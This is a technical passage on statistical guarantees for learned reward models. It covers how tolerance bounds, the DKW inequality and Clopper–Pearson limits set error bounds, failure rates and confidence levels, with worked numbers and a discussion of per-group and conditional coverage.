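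With n = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.05, rank 961 has a 6.0% chance of covering less than 95% of cases, and rank 962 has a 4.4% chance. The rule therefore gives k = 962 and ε = 0.12. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of cases have an error above 0.12. Requiring this confidence raises the bound by 11 ranks, or 0.01 in this set.

Hulsman's tables list n − k, the number of errors allowed above the bound. At 95% confidence and n = 1,000, this number is 84 for α = 0.10, 38 for α = 0.05 and 4 for α = 0.01. The corresponding ranks k are 916, 962 and 996, which give error bounds of 0.09, 0.12 and 0.27 in the example. In the mixed set, the 916th smallest error is 0.106, so that set supports ε = 0.11 with α = 0.10 and 95% confidence, as claimed without proof in section 1.

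At α = 0.001, no rank gives a valid bound, because even the largest of 1,000 errors covers too little with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Hulsman's table shows a 0 here, which is easy to misread because a 0 elsewhere can mean that the largest error does qualify.

The tolerance bound also implies a guarantee about the next case. If any method guarantees a failure rate of at most α with confidence 1 − δ, its average failure rate is at most α + δ − αδ, which is 9.75% here. The average failure rate for rank 962 is much lower, at 3.9%, because the average coverage of rank k is k/(n + 1).

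Samuel Wilks introduced this kind of bound in 1941 for samples of a single continuous quantity. Vovk showed that split conformal prediction applies Wilks's method to the errors of an already trained model, so the same binomial calculation works for both.

As section 1 noted, the confidence layer requires independent draws; exchangeability is not enough. If the calibration set is the first 1,000 cards from a shuffled deck of 1,001 different cards, it determines the last card, so the probability that this card falls within the bound is either 0 or 1. That probability doesn't follow a Beta distribution, and a large calibration set doesn't bring it close to 95%. This problem can be partly avoided when R̂ will score many future cases. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* cites a result that, if a long run of future cases is exchangeable with the calibration set, the share of those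 cases within the bound settles at a value that follows a Beta distribution as the run grows.

### The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality: every failure rate at once

The tolerance rule requires the analyst to choose α in advance. An analyst who instead picks the best-looking ε and α after seeing the sorted errors has in effect tested many claims, and the 95% confidence doesn't apply to the one selected.

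The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality permits this kind of choice. Let F̂(t) be the share of calibration errors that are at most t. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality

F̂(t) − F(t) ≤ √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

holds for every t at once. The share in the calibration set can therefore overstate the true share by no more than this margin, wherever the analyst looks. To cover 1 − α of all cases, the rule takes the quantile at 1 − α plus the margin:

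k = ⌈ n( 1 − α + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) ) ⌉

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.0387. With α = 0.05, the quantile level is 0.9887, so k is 989 and ε is 0.19. The same calibration set also gives bounds for other tolerances. At most 12.3% of cases have an error above 0.09, at most 7.7% above 0.12, and at most 4.3% above 0.27. All of these bounds hold together with 95% confidence.

For one value of t fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality already gives the same margin. The surprising part is that covering all values of t costs nothing extra. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, proves it by moving t down from the top of the scale and tracking the quantity

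M(t) = (1 + λ/F(t))^(nF̂(t)) / (1 + λ)ⁿ

for a fixed positive number λ. Its expected value is 1 at every t with F(t) above zero. Given its value at a higher t, its expected value at a lower t is the same, which makes it a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Doob's maximal inequality, a nonnegative martingale that starts with an expected value of 1 has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. M(t) becomes large when F̂(t) is well above F(t), so this one step limits the excess at every t. Choosing λ well then gives the stated margin. Pascal Massart had proved the inequality with the best possible constant in 1990, under a mild restriction on δ that Reeve's proof removes.

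The DKW margin is wide near the top of the list because it is the same at every threshold. The share of errors below a threshold varies most from sample to sample when the true share is one half. At a true share of 95%, its standard deviation is only 44% as large. Reeve's theorem also has a local form, whose margin depends on the part of the distribution under study. For all failure rates up to 10%, this form reduces the example's margin from 0.0387 to 0.0224, which lowers the rank for α = 0.05 from 989 to 973.

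A developer who can choose a few failure rates in advance does better still with the tolerance rule. Setting δ to 1% for each of α = 0.10, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005 gives ranks 922, 966, 998 and 1,000. The chance that any of the four claims is false is at most 4%, the sum of the four values of δ. DKW at 95% confidence requires ranks 939 and 989 for the first two claims and cannot support the other two.

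Hoeffding's inequality is similarly loose in audits of AI systems. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with a known answer key. Each audit estimated a model's accuracy from a random sample of answers labelled correct or incorrect, and they ran 5,000 audits at each of five sample sizes. For GPT-5.5, whose true accuracy was 80.5%, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points with 200 labels spread proportionally across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. If these errors are roughly normal, about 4% of audits miss by more than five points, whereas Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that at most 74% do.

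### The smallest usable calibration set

No rule of this kind can report a bound above the largest measured error, short of falling back on the end of the scale. The smallest usable calibration set is therefore the smallest one for which rank n qualifies. Under the tolerance rule, the largest of n errors covers too little only if all n cases fall within the lowest 1 − α of the distribution. This has probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so the condition is

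(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For α = δ = 0.05 this gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59 cases. The conformal rule needs n to be at least (1 − α)/α so that its rank is at most n, and the DKW rule needs n to be at least ln(1/δ)/(2α²) so that its margin is at most α.

| Failure rate α | Split conformal, average only | Tolerance bound, 95% confidence | DKW, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
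| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 1,497,867 |

For small α, the tolerance column is close to 3/α, because ln(1/0.05) is almost 3. At 99% confidence it is about 4.6/α. The DKW column grows as 1/α², so reducing the failure rate tenfold requires about a hundred times as many labels.

A set of the minimum size, 59 cases, gives a valid but crude bound. ε is then the largest error, so one careless label can determine it. The bound also covers 59/60, or 98.3%, of cases on average, when only 95% is required. With a larger set, ε can be an error ranked closer to the 95% quantile. The tolerance rule selects the 99th smallest of 100 errors, the 962nd of 1,000, the 9,537th of 10,000 and the 95,114th of 100,000.

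### Why a fitted normal curve can mislead

An analyst with too few labels for a small α might fit a smooth curve, usually a normal curve, to the errors and read the bound from its tail. In the running example, if R̂ − R is normal with mean zero, 95% of errors lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. Setting 1.96 standard deviations equal to the 951st error, 0.11, gives a standard deviation of 0.056. Under the fitted curve, the 99% quantile is 0.145 and the 99.9% quantile is 0.185.

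The 990th smallest error in the set is 0.20, but the fitted value is 0.145. At least twelve of the 1,000 errors are 0.19 or more, although the curve implies that only one in 1,000 exceeds 0.185. Under the curve, an error as large as 0.41 would occur less than once in a trillion cases, yet the set contains one. The fit agrees with the data at 95%, where there are plenty of errors to check it against, but fails further out, where the analyst wanted to rely on it. The tolerance rule would have given no answer at α = 0.001, because it needs 2,995 cases and the set has only 1,000.

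The errors of a real reward model can be far from normally distributed. *Know What You Don't Know* measured the errors of two process reward models, Qwen-PRM and Shepherd-PRM, which score individual steps in a solution to a mathematics problem. The researchers interpreted each score as the probability that continuing from that step would lead to a correct answer. To estimate the true probability, they had a language model complete the solution many times and counted the correct endings. The reward models tended to overestimate, and some of the error distributions had a separate peak near +1, where the reward model was almost certain of success but the completions almost always failed. This pattern was strongest for weaker language models and for harder problems unlike those in training. A normal curve has one peak and thin, symmetrical tails, so it would assign almost no probability to these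 failures.

Some evidence does support normal tails, but for the scores R̂, whereas an error bound needs the distribution of R̂ − R. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that one reward model gave to a small language model's answers to competition mathematics questions. Most of each distribution was skewed or had several peaks, but the top 20% of scores followed a normal curve closely in all nine additional examples tested. Fitting only the tail of the scores is therefore more defensible than fitting their whole distribution.

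*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a light tail in the rewards strongly indicates a light tail in the errors. This is plausible, because very large positive errors would usually produce very large scores. But a light tail in the rewards doesn't give the size of the errors, and an error that gives a bad answer an ordinary score doesn't show up in the tail of R̂. The researchers scored 16,000 randomly sampled texts with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. They also searched directly for text with an extremely high reward, because random sampling explores the far tail inefficiently.

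### Bounds from training theory

All three rules treat R̂ as a fixed function, so they work equally well whether it has ten parameters or ten billion. Other research derives error bounds from the training data. These bounds need no held-out labels and can predict how quickly the error will fall as the training set grows. But the training data determine which function the developer gets, so the bounds have to allow for all the functions that training might have produced. This requires assumptions about the model class.

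Rademacher complexity measures the size of a function class by how well its functions can match random labels. A class that matches them well can also fit the noise in real data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this measure to bound the expected loss of a reward model trained on preferences. If rewards and parameters are bounded, the loss approaches the lowest the class can achieve as the amount of data grows. However, the loss measures how well the model predicts choices, and even the best function in the class may be far from R.

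Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, bound the error in the parameters instead. They point out that earlier bounds depend on things a developer cannot compute, such as the unknown best parameters or the complexity of the class. One earlier bound for nonlinear reward functions doesn't shrink to zero even with unlimited data. Their own bound does, but it requires that:

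- some setting of the model's parameters reproduces R exactly;
- the reward and its derivatives with respect to the parameters stay within known limits;
- the preference pairs carry information about every direction in which the parameters could change (in their terms, the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the data is above zero).

The main term of the bound also shows how much data it needs. For d parameters and n preference pairs, it is

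√( (d + 2√(d ln(2/δ)) + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n )

and the theorem divides this by a number that is never more than 1/4. The result limits, to a first approximation, the root-mean-square error in the reward differences between the answers in the training pairs. Their experiment used a simulated running robot and a reward model with 84 parameters, trained at first on 100 preference pairs. At 95% confidence, the formula gives a bound of at least 4.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a difference of 4.5 separates an even choice from a 99% preference. A model with a billion parameters would need more than 16 billion pairs to bring the bound down to 1.

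Chen and colleagues report no numerical value for the bound ε in this experiment. Instead, they use the theory to decide which data to collect to improve R̂. R̂ initially predicted 73.4% of preferences correctly. Training on 50 more trajectories chosen at random raised its accuracy to 77.4%, while training on 50 chosen to strengthen the weakest direction in the data raised it to 96.4%.

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, do report numbers. They study process reward models trained on labels from formal verification tools, programs that check logic and proofs automatically. Their bound is of the PAC-Bayesian type, which applies to a probability distribution over models. The developer chooses one distribution before seeing the data and obtains another after training, and the bound grows with the distance between them. In outline, it says:

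average error on new tasks ≤ training error + label error rate + difference between training and new tasks + penalties for the model class and for limited data

The paper reports a bound 1.5 to 2.3 times the measured error on six benchmarks, and 1.9 times on average. That would be unusually tight for a large neural network, but the paper's tables cast doubt on it. One table gives the bound as an accuracy of 76.3%, against a measured 78.6%. The corresponding error rates are 23.7% and 21.4%, so the bound there is only 1.1 times the measured error.

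Another table varies the difference between training and new tasks, which is one of the terms added together in the theorem's bound. When this term is 0.30, the table gives the whole bound as 0.252. A sum of nonnegative terms cannot be smaller than any one of them, so 0.252 cannot be the theorem's bound. The paper also describes adjustable weights on two of the terms, but the theorem has no such weights. The tightness reported in the paper is therefore not good evidence about what PAC-Bayesian bounds can achieve for reward models.

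Even a sound bound of this type would limit only the average error, which constrains the failure rate only loosely (section 1). If the average error is at most 0.152, the lowest bound that Rahman and Alsharari report, up to 30% of cases could still have an error above 0.5. In the running example, 3.8% of the held-out errors exceed ε = 0.12, and the tolerance rule guarantees a failure rate of at most 5% at that ε. This limit is 1.3 times the observed share, and the guarantee requires no assumption about how R̂ was built.

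## Choosing the error bound, failure rate and confidence together

The binomial calculation behind the tolerance rule connects four numbers: the error bound ε, the failure rate α, the risk δ of a misleading calibration set and the number n of calibration cases. An analyst can choose three of them, and the data determine the fourth. Choosing α, δ and n gives ε, as in section 3. Choosing ε, δ and n gives the smallest failure rate that the data support. Choosing ε, α and δ gives the number of cases to label.

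That last question may have no answer. In the running example, 84 of the 1,000 invented errors from section 3 exceed 0.09. If the true share is close to 8.4%, no amount of labelling will support α = 0.05 at ε = 0.09. The developer must then accept a larger ε or α, or train a better R̂.

Once ε, α and n are chosen, we can calculate the strength of the evidence. In the example, ten errors exceed 0.20. If 2% of all errors exceeded 0.20, a calibration set of 1,000 would contain ten or fewer such errors only about 1% of the time. This 1% is a p-value, and it is good evidence that the failure rate is below 2%. However, an analyst who did not fix δ beforehand should not report it as 99% confidence.

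### Starting from the rates

Someone who already knows the required α and δ can read ε off the sorted errors. The table gives ε for the running example at 95% confidence, assuming the labels are accurate. If two learned scores differ by more than the gap in the last column, and both errors are within the bound, their order must be correct.

| Failure rate α | Error bound ε | What the developer can claim | Safe gap between scores |
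|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | At least 90% of new answers have a learned score within 0.09 of the true reward | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | At least 95% are within 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | At least 99% are within 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.001 | 1 (the full range) | Nothing that the scale does not already ensure | None |

The error bound in the first row is tight, but it misses one answer in ten. The bound in the third row misses only one in a hundred, but it is so wide that a learned score of 0.80 could belong to an answer worth anything from 0.53 to 1. The last row is empty because 1,000 cases are too few for α = 0.001.

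How fast ε rises as α falls depends on R̂. In section 1's mixed set, which has a heavier tail, the same ranks give error bounds of 0.11, 0.15 and 0.66. The first two are close to those in the table, but the third is above 0.5 and therefore empty (section 1).

### Starting from the use

The rates alone don't show whether an ε of 0.12 is small enough. That depends on how people will use the scores, so it often makes more sense to fix ε first, based on the size of error that would change a decision.

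Suppose that on the rating form an acceptable answer is worth 0.8 and an unacceptable one 0.4. Half the gap between them is 0.20. If R̂ is off by at most 0.20 on each answer, the acceptable answer scores at least 0.6 and the unacceptable one at most 0.6, so R̂ can tie them but not reverse them. An error above 0.20 can put an answer on the wrong side of 0.6. The developer therefore sets ε = 0.20 and asks how often errors exceed it.

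Ten of the 1,000 calibration errors do. The observed share is 1%, but the true share could be higher, and the Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, gives a limit. If m of n errors exceed ε, the upper limit is the value of α that solves

Pr[ Binomial(n, α) ≤ m ] = δ

If the failure rate were above the limit, the probability of m or fewer failures in a sample of n would be below δ. For m = 10, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 1.7%. It comes from solving the tolerance rule's equation for the failure rate instead of the rank. Software can compute it as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(m + 1, n − m) distribution. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses this form to limit the error rate of a language model that grades answers.

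Many programs return a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its upper end here is 1.8%. The textbook normal approximation gives 1.5%, which is too low. With no failures, it gives a limit of zero however small the sample size n, while the exact limit is close to 3/n at 95% confidence.

A limit of 1.7% means that up to 17,000 of a million answers drawn from D could have errors large enough to change the decision. The limit doubles for comparisons. If two answers are each drawn from D, the chance that at least one has an error above 0.20 is at most 3.4%.

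If labels can be off by up to b, the analyst subtracts b from the margin before counting errors. With b = 0.05, the analyst counts measured errors above 0.15. The example has at least twelve of these, so the limit on the failure rate would be at least 1.9%. With b = 0.20, the margin is zero, and the developer needs better labels before any calculation is worthwhile.

Some uses have no natural gap between acceptable and unacceptable error, but there may still be a level above which the tolerance has no effect. *PAC Reasoning* sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons at length. Its tolerance limits the average loss compared with always using the slow model, so a tolerance above the loss from always using the fast model would restrict nothing. In a test on open-ended questions with the tolerance set at 0.08, the average loss was 0.06 and the method saved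 more than 40% of the tokens.

### What each number costs

Lowering δ requires few extra calibration cases. The smallest calibration set that can support α = 0.05 grows from 59 cases at 95% confidence to 90 at 99% and 135 at 99.9%. Each tenfold reduction in δ adds about 45 cases, because the minimum is proportional to ln(1/δ). With ε fixed at 0.20 and ten failures in 1,000 cases, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% raises the upper limit on the failure rate only from 1.7% to 2.4%.

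The minimum number of labels grows roughly as 1/α (section 3), so reducing α tenfold requires about ten times as many. Rare failures seldom appear in a sample, so 1,000 cases without a failure are only weak evidence that the failure rate is zero rather than one in 1,000.

More labels also can't push the limit below the true failure rate. If the developer labelled 9,000 more cases, for a total of 10,000, and 100 of the total had errors above 0.20, the limit would fall from 1.7% to 1.2%. Of that 1.2%, 1 percentage point is the failure rate of R̂ itself.

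When a system can decline to judge, a strict α can greatly reduce the number of cases it judges. Badshah and colleagues had a language model mark answers to factual questions as right or wrong, search the web if it was unsure, and abstain if it was still unsure. Here α is the tolerated share of wrong verdicts among those the judge gives. They set δ at 0.05 and calibrated on 1,000 questions from each of four collections. On TriviaQA, a relatively easy collection, the judge Qwen3-14B gave a verdict on 98% of one model's answers at α = 0.15, 78% at 0.10 and 21% at 0.05. On the harder Natural Questions, with answers from a stronger model, none of the four judges gave a verdict on more than 1% of answers at α = 0.05.

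Lowering δ takes few extra cases, so a developer who certifies many reward functions can lower it for each one. Twenty claims at 95% confidence each could include one false claim on average. Setting δ to 0.25% for each keeps the chance of any false claim at or below 5%, and raises the minimum sample for α = 0.05 from 59 cases to 117. Lowering δ much further has little benefit, because δ covers only bad luck in drawing the calibration set. With 270 cases, δ could be one in a million, but the chance that raters share a bias, or that users' questions have changed since the labelling, is far greater than that and doesn't fall as δ does.

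### Choosing after seeing the errors

The analyst can fix α and let the errors determine ε, or fix ε and let the errors determine α. If the analyst picks both after looking at the errors, the stated confidence no longer applies, as section 3 noted.

By chance, one calibration set may have unusually few errors above 0.12, and another unusually few above 0.27. An analyst who searches the sorted list of errors for the most attractive pair of ε and α therefore tends to choose an ε at which the calibration set understates the true failure rate.

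*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) describes an analyst who asks for 95% prediction sets from a two-class classifier, finds that most of the sets contain both classes and are useless, and switches to 80%. The standard guarantee then no longer applies, because it assumes that the level does not depend on the data. With a learned reward, an analyst may be similarly tempted to raise α when α = 0.01 gives a disappointing error bound of 0.27.

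The simplest remedy is to write down ε or α, together with δ and n, before anyone computes the errors. An analyst who doesn't know what values are realistic can look at a pilot sample first. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla mention a version that uses a separate part of the data only to choose the level. Splitting the data this way leaves fewer cases for training and calibration, and the final bound may be somewhat larger or smaller than the pilot suggested.

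The other main remedy is a bound that holds at every level at once, such as the DKW bound from section 3. Much of its protection covers levels that nobody would choose. By Sarkar and Kuchibhotla's formula, a DKW bound with 95% confidence over all levels has at most about a four in a billion chance of failing when used only at α = 0.05. They recommend Lutz Dümbgen and Jon Wellner's band, which is much narrower near the ends of the distribution, where small failure rates lie. It is harder to compute because its critical value comes from simulation.

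The Bonferroni correction divides δ among candidates chosen in advance, as in section 3's example with four failure rates. Because a much smaller δ raises each limit only modestly, the list can be fairly long. If the analyst considers the 100 tolerances 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, each limit has a δ of 0.0005. At ε = 0.20 the limit on the failure rate is then 2.5%, compared with 1.7% for a single tolerance chosen beforehand and 4.9% under DKW.

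Badshah and colleagues search over many more options because they choose two thresholds together, one for verdicts before the web search and one for verdicts after it. With 1,000 calibration questions, there are up to a million pairs. Their theorem covers any one pair fixed in advance, and they report a Bonferroni version to account for the search. With a million pairs, that version would need at least 328 accepted verdicts without a mistake to support α = 0.05, instead of 59. In the main experiments, which use the uncorrected search, the average error rate over 100 random splits stayed at or below α everywhere. This result is encouraging, but an average close to the target doesn't show that 95% of calibrations met it.

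Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the claims. The analyst tests the claims in a fixed order, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The probability of accepting any false claim is still at most δ. *PAC Reasoning* proves this for its own thresholds, and the same argument applies here. The analyst cannot accept any false claim without accepting the earliest one on the list. The distribution D and the list determine which claim that is, regardless of the data, so its test wrongly passes with probability at most δ.

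In the running example, the list might be:

1. ε = 0.20 with α = 0.05
2. ε = 0.20 with α = 0.02
3. ε = 0.12 with α = 0.05
4. ε = 0.12 with α = 0.04
5. ε = 0.27 with α = 0.01

The first three claims pass, with 95% confidence that all three are true at once. The fourth fails, because 38 errors exceed 0.12 and the limit is just under 5%. The analyst must stop there and give up the fifth claim, although it would have passed on its own. The claims that the developer most needs should therefore come first.

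*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested this approach on language models that judge which of two summaries people would prefer. The target was 90% agreement with the human majority among the cases judged, with δ = 0.1, and the method was calibrated on 500 cases. It starts with a very strict confidence threshold and relaxes it step by step, computing an exact binomial limit each time. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it met the target in 90.8% of runs. A simpler method, which took the loosest threshold at which GPT-4's observed disagreement was below 10%, met the target in 47.5% of runs. That low rate reflects both the search over thresholds and the lack of any allowance for sampling error. The careful method judged 55.7% of cases and the simpler one 57.7%, so the added protection seems to have left few extra cases unjudged, though the comparison is not exact because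 the careful method also used two cheaper models as judges.

A newer approach uses e-values, measures of evidence that remain valid under some choices made after seeing the data. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) uses them to let a neural network choose a coverage level for each example while keeping a statistical guarantee.

### Weighing rare large errors against common small ones

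A smaller error bound ε is not always better, even at the same α and δ. In an invented example, 99% of one reward function's errors are 0.05 and 1% are 0.9, while 99% of another's are 0.12 and 1% are 0.2. At α = 0.01, the first has the smaller bound, 0.05 against 0.12, even though its largest errors are 0.9 and the second's are only 0.2.

Now suppose that an error of up to 0.20 does harm equal to its size, for example by making a good answer slightly worse, while a larger error lets an unacceptable answer through and does 100 units of harm. The expected harm per answer is

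- first function: 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.05
- second function: 0.99 × 0.12 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.12

The function with the smaller ε causes almost nine times as much harm. It would be the better choice only if each unacceptable answer let through caused less than about seven units of harm.

The same reasoning can guide the choice between claims about a single R̂. Let h(e) be the harm from an error of size e, and assume that larger errors never do less harm. If at most a share α of errors exceed ε, and no error exceeds 1, then

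expected harm ≤ (1 − α) × h(ε) + α × h(1)

The next table applies this to the three usable claims from the running example, with the harm of the worst possible error set to 1.

| Claim | Limit if harm equals the error | Limit if harm is the error to the fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.09, α = 0.10 | 0.181 | 0.100 |
| ε = 0.12, α = 0.05 | 0.164 | 0.050 |
| ε = 0.27, α = 0.01 | 0.277 | 0.015 |

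If harm is proportional to the error, the middle claim gives the lowest limit. If harm rises steeply, so that small errors hardly matter, the claim with the largest ε is best and the one with the smallest ε is worst.

An analyst can also use all three claims together. At least 90% of errors are then at most 0.09, another 5% at most 0.12, another 4% at most 0.27, and only the last 1% can be as large as 1. The limits become 0.108 and 0.010, both lower than any single claim gives. Each claim has a 5% risk of being false, so the combined confidence is at least 85%. Lowering δ for each claim would restore 95% confidence but require slightly higher ranks.

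The hard part is choosing h, which no calibration set can supply. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, using software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They cite an app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the population. Accuracy also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which is a judgment about harm even if nobody intended one.

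The absolute error |R̂ − R| has the same defect, because it is the same whether the learned reward overrates a dangerous answer by 0.3 or underrates a good one by 0.3. A developer who cares mainly about overrating can count only the cases where R̂ − R exceeds ε and apply the Clopper–Pearson limit to that count.

### Tolerances in rules and published tests

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote in April 2026, no adopted standard, guideline or court decision had clarified the phrase. European standards bodies were drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, which the researchers expected to cover procedure and let companies decide acceptable error rates. They argue that a uniform threshold couldn't work, because setting one means deciding how much harm is tolerable in a particular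 setting. They suggest that a melanoma detector that replaces dermatologists' check-ups would have to outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a family doctor might not need to be as accurate.

The Act does require developers to choose their thresholds before testing. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires testing "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A developer who picks ε and α after seeing the errors would have trouble meeting this requirement and would also lose the statistical guarantee, because both depend on fixing the thresholds in advance. An amendment has delayed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

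The US regulation on the strength of aircraft materials, eCFR's *§ 25.613 Material strength properties and material design values*, sets numerical requirements in the same form as the claim about a learned reward. If the failure of a single part would make a component lose its structural integrity, the material must reach the strength assumed in the design with 99% probability and 95% confidence. If other parts would safely take over the load, 90% probability with 95% confidence is enough. In the notation used here, δ is 0.05 in both cases, and α is 0.01 or 0.10, depending on the consequences of a failure.

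In the running example, the two standards would give error bounds of 0.27 and 0.09. The stricter standard might suit a reward function that is the only check on an agent. The looser one might suit a reward function backed by other checks, but only if those checks work when R̂ fails. A second reward function trained on the same raters' scores may share R̂'s mistakes and so provide little backup. The regulation also permits higher design values if someone tests a specimen of each individual item before use. For a learned reward, the nearest equivalent would be to have a person check every answer that matters.

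Neither the AI Act nor the aircraft rule sets a tolerance for a learned reward, and research papers usually leave the choice to the user. Brown and colleagues' test of an agent's alignment has three free parameters: the tolerated loss of value, the chance of passing a bad agent and the chance of failing a good one. *PAC Reasoning* lets the user set both the tolerance and the confidence. The values used in experiments vary. Jung and colleagues allow 10% disagreement at 90% confidence in their test on summaries, while Badshah and colleagues try error rates from 5% to 25% at 95% confidence. These values show what the methods can achieve on particular data sets, but a developer who copies them still has to work out whether the resulting harm is acceptable.

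## Error bounds that vary from case to case

A failure rate of 5% leaves open which cases fail. Suppose that 90% of the cases in D are easy and 1% of them have an error above ε, while the other 10% are hard and 41% of them do. The overall failure rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%

so the claim with α = 0.05 is true, although 82% of all failures fall on the hard cases. Comparisons are worse still. If a question is hard, all the answers to it may be hard cases, and the chance that at least one of two such answers has an error above ε can then reach 82%.

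*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions can have 95% coverage even if they are wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage among older patients is high enough to compensate. Statisticians call the average coverage over all cases marginal coverage, and the coverage for each individual case conditional coverage. The rules in section 3 guarantee only marginal coverage.

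### A separate bound for each group

A developer who suspects that some kinds of case are harder can divide the cases into groups, for example by topic or language, and apply section 3's rules to each group's errors separately. The conformal rank then gives each group its own average guarantee, and the tolerance rank gives each group a failure rate of at most α with confidence 1 − δ. The grouping must rely on features visible without a human label, because the error on a new answer is unknown.

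In the example, suppose the shared bound is 0.12 and R̂ − R is normal with mean zero within each group. A 5% failure rate in each group then gives bounds of 0.09 for easy questions and 0.29 for hard ones. The safe gap between two scores is twice the bound, so it falls from 0.24 to 0.18 on easy questions and rises to 0.58 on hard ones, where R̂ can seldom rank answers reliably.

This protection requires more labels. At α = 0.05 and 95% confidence, each group needs at least 59 calibration cases. If hard cases make up 10% of D, a random sample needs about 590 cases to include 59 hard ones, and a group that makes up 1% of D would require about 5,900. Sampling directly from the small group avoids most of this labelling. If the claims for ten groups must all hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, dividing δ equally among them raises the minimum to 104 cases per group, or 1,040 in total.

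Groups can also overlap, as medical questions and questions in Spanish do. Barber and colleagues handle this by computing a bound for each group, at a slightly higher rank than usual, and giving each case the largest bound among its groups. The average guarantee then holds within every listed group that makes up at least a chosen share of D.

A group that nobody listed has no such protection. To protect every possible group that makes up at least 10% of D, a developer could reduce the overall failure rate to 0.5%. Even if all the failures fell in one such group, its failure rate would be at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%. In the running example, this moves the conformal rank from 951 to 996 and raises ε from 0.11 to 0.27. This is a large increase, but Barber and colleagues prove that without assumptions about D, no method with this guarantee can produce intervals that are much shorter on average than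 this crude approach does.

### Why no method can cover every single case

If each group contains only one case, the guarantee becomes conditional, meaning that for any given answer, the interval must contain the true reward with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the calibration set. Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, any method that does so must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every case that has no chance of recurring exactly.

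This is because the calibration set contains no copy of the new case. A second distribution could be identical to D except in a tiny region around that case, where the true reward takes some other value. Both distributions would almost always produce the same calibration set, so the interval has to allow for the other value as well. Since this argument works for any value, the interval must include each possible reward with probability at least 1 − α. On a scale from 0 to 1 with α = 0.05, its average length is at least 0.95. Written questions can recur exactly, but most recur far too rarely to appear in a calibration set of 1,000.

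The problem remains when R is the average of many raters' scores. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for intervals meant to contain a case's mean or median.

If we assume smoothness, meaning that similar cases have similar errors, neighbouring cases can stand in for the missing copies, and coverage can approach 1 − α for individual cases as the data grow. This assumption is doubtful for language, because adding the word "not" can turn a good answer into a dangerous one.

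### Dividing errors by a predicted spread

Bounds can still adapt to each case if the developer accepts a guarantee that holds only on average. One method trains a second model, σ̂(x), to predict the typical size of R̂'s error on case x. The analyst divides each calibration error by its σ̂, takes the conformal rank of the ratios, and calls the result q. The bound for a new case is then

ε(x) = q × σ̂(x)

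This keeps the average guarantee however poor σ̂ is, provided that the developer fitted it without the calibration set. How well the bound protects hard cases depends entirely on σ̂. In the example with normal errors, typical errors are about 3.1 times as large on hard cases as on easy ones. If σ̂ reproduces this ratio, the method gives the same bounds as separate groups would, without anyone defining the groups. If σ̂ treats hard errors as only twice as large, the bounds fall between the two extremes. With enough calibration cases to make sampling error negligible, the results are:

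| Method | Easy: bound | Easy: failures | Hard: bound | Hard: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bound for all | 0.12 | 1% | 0.12 | 41% |
| σ̂ with a ratio of 2 | 0.10 | 3.6% | 0.20 | 18% |
| Separate groups, or σ̂ with the right ratio | 0.09 | 5% | 0.29 | 5% |

All three rows have an overall failure rate of 5%, so a check of the overall rate alone could not distinguish them.

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, point out that developers usually fit σ̂ to the errors on the training cases, which are misleadingly small. A large neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly, and its training errors are then a poor guide to where it will go wrong. Fitting σ̂ to a third set of labelled cases would avoid this but needs more labels. Using σ̂ also widens the intervals unnecessarily if the errors are equally spread everywhere, probably because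 σ̂ adds noise.

### Conformalized quantile regression

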